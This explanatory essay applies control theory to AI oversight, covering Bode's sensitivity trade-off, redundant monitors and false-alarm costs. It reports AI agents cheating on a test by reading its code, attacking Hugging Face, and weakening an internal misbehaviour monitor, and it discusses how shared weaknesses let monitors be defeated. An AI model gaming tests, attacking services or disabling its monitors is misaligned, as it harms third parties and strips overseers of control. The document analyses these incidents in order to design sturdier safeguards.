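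Agents can also learn to exploit the test itself. In the July incident, most of the agents had already obtained the right answer to their task by cheating. Some had read the test's public code, which also checked whether an agent had used the intended method. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the answer alone would not count. The version OpenAI was running didn't check the method, so the extra attacks did not help them. A stricter test, or even the belief that a test is stricter, can provoke more harmful behaviour if agents respond by cheating more.

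Training can reinforce such cheating, creating positive feedback. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the test's code became more common during one of the runs used to train the model responsible. Training then rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

A common remedy is to keep some tests out of training, so that the model gets no reward for passing them. This protects the tests only partly. If a company discards every model that fails one of them and tries again, it is still selecting models by that test, and some will pass by luck or by hiding the fault. The test stays informative for longer if the company uses it rarely and investigates the cause of a failure before retraining.

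### The waterbed effect

A damper that suppresses slow disturbances may amplify fast ones. Engineers describe this trade-off using sensitivity, the ratio of a disturbance's size with feedback to its size without feedback. Feedback halves a disturbance at a sensitivity of 0.5 and doubles it at 2.

The American engineer Hendrik Bode proved that, under certain conditions, the logarithm of the sensitivity adds up to zero over all frequencies. If feedback pushes the sensitivity below 1 at some frequencies, it must therefore raise it above 1 at others, much as pressing down on one part of a waterbed lifts another. Stein compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The result, called Bode's sensitivity integral, holds under these conditions:

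- The system is linear, so a disturbance twice as large has exactly twice the effect, and its behaviour doesn't change over time.
- It is stable both with and without the feedback.
- The loop responds weakly to very fast disturbances. At high frequencies, each doubling of the frequency cuts the response to a quarter or less.

If the system is unstable without feedback, the total is above zero, so amplification outweighs suppression. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft, was unstable by design. Stein calculated that any controller giving it the desired performance would have to amplify some disturbances about 1.75 times. Several teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only with an exemption from the usual stability requirements.

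The trade-off can be more favourable if the loop's response to fast disturbances falls off more slowly than the third condition requires. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives an example where the suppression outweighs the amplification. But software usually corrects in separate steps, and Chen's University of Washington lecture notes, *Principles of Feedback Design*, show that the trade-off then no longer depends on the third condition, which makes it harder to avoid.

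Suppose an operator measures a deviation every day and the next day makes an adjustment that would exactly cancel it.

| Outside disturbance, day by day | Remaining deviation |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −2, 2, −2 |

The correction removes the steady disturbance completely but doubles the alternating one, which has reversed by the time the correction takes effect. Disturbances that repeat every six days keep their full size. If the operator corrects only half of each deviation, the alternating disturbance grows by a third instead of doubling, but about twice as much of a slow disturbance remains as with full correction.

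The same thing could happen to a company that sets its agents' call limit every hour according to the previous hour's load. If busy and quiet hours alternated, the limit would be loose when the service was busy and tight when it was idle.

Bode's result does not strictly apply to markets, social media users or AI agents, because they are nonlinear and change over time. It is still a good reason to test a damper against both fast and slow disturbances. A test that covers only the problem the damper was built for could miss other disturbances that the damper amplifies.

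### When the system acts on its regulator

Unlike a room, which cannot rewire its thermostat, an AI system can sometimes weaken the damper meant to control it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened parts of a system for detecting their misbehaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Disabling only part of a damper can turn a fading deviation into a growing one. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% each round and a damper then removes 30% of it. The loop gain is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the deviation fades. If the system disables half of the damper, so that it removes only 15%, the gain rises to 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 and the deviation doubles every 35 rounds. That growth is slow enough for an operator to mistake it for normal variation.

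An agent can work against a damper without wanting to escape control. An agent pursuing a goal is a kind of negative feedback, since it keeps acting to reduce the distance between the present state and the goal. A blocked connection increases that distance, so the agent may look for a way round it as it would for any other obstacle. profserious makes the similar point that systems often compensate for attempts to change them.

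The July incident fits this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. Accepting "I could not solve this" as a legitimate result would give agents less reason to try to get past the barriers. It would also encourage them to give up too early, so developers would need to reward persistence on difficult but possible tasks.

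Developers can also make dampers harder for an agent to disable. Leveson describes how designers prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Arming the weapon requires a unique signal of human intent, complex enough that a fire or an electrical fault is very unlikely to produce it. Similarly, an AI system could be designed so that a monitor can be switched off only after a person approves the shutdown through a channel that the agent can't write to. The agent's ordinary instructions would then never count as permission.

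Several monitors can outvote a faulty one. Stein explains that a majority vote needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures, so three channels tolerate one failure and five tolerate two. A design error that all the channels share defeats the vote. The Airbus A320 therefore uses two brands of processor, with software that separate teams wrote in different programming languages. This helps, but Leveson says neither data nor theory supports the claim that multiple versions of a program achieve ultra-high reliability, because separately written versions often share faults. An agent can also deliberately exploit a weakness that all the monitors share, while a random fault would hit it only by chance.

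The people in charge are part of the damper too, and a system can influence them without breaking any rule. For example, users become reluctant to switch off an agent that saves them hours of work. Someone who doesn't benefit from the growth is therefore better placed to decide when to stop it, but may know less about the system.

### What damping costs

Dangerous events are rare, so most of even an accurate monitor's alarms are false. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. A second monitor is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first's.

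| When a session stops | Dangerous sessions caught, on average | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| The only monitor objects | 9 of 10 | about 1,000 |
| Either of two monitors objects | 9.9 of 10 | about 1,990 |
| Both monitors object | 8.1 of 10 | about 10 |

With one monitor, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each stop costs £10, the company spends about £1,100 for every dangerous session it stops. If both monitors must object, it spends only about £22, but it misses about two dangerous sessions a day instead of one. The saving is smaller if the monitors share false alarms. Stopping only when both object suits cases where a missed session does little damage, and stopping when either objects suits cases where the damage is irreversible.

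A stricter alarm can also slow people's reactions if it produces frequent false alarms. Leveson notes that people become insensitive to a warning that appears too often or lasts too long. A protective system can itself cause harm. Her example is the emergency self-destruct system on French weather balloons, which does damage if someone triggers it by mistake.

Monitoring uses computing power, and pauses delay products. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that these costs will reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to build the most advanced models. A cost that rises in proportion to computing power burdens large and small developers about equally, but the cost of designing a monitoring system burdens small developers more. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by paying for monitoring tools that anyone can use.

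A damper can also suppress positive feedback that people want. A system that learns from its mistakes while in use gets better, attracts more users and so has more mistakes to learn from. But Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from people on Twitter in 2016, began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. A ban on learning during use would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented any useful learning. Developers can instead collect the lessons and test them before each update. This keeps most of the benefit, but the system repeats known mistakes until the next update.

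Slowing everything down can be dangerous because it also slows security fixes. Suppose each organisation that installs a fix helps another to install it, so the number of protected organisations doubles every two hours. Starting from one, the fix reaches about 1,000 organisations in 20 hours. If a rate limit on automated software changes stretched the doubling time to four hours, this would take 40 hours. Attackers wouldn't obey the limit, so they would have an extra 20 hours to attack organisations that didn't yet have the fix.

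Exempting security fixes from the limit would avoid the delay, but attackers could then disguise harmful code as a fix. The exemption would therefore require verifying who wrote each fix. Installing each fix on a few machines first would also catch some faulty ones. Even an hour-long trial would delay a fix far less than a limit that slowed every step of its spread.
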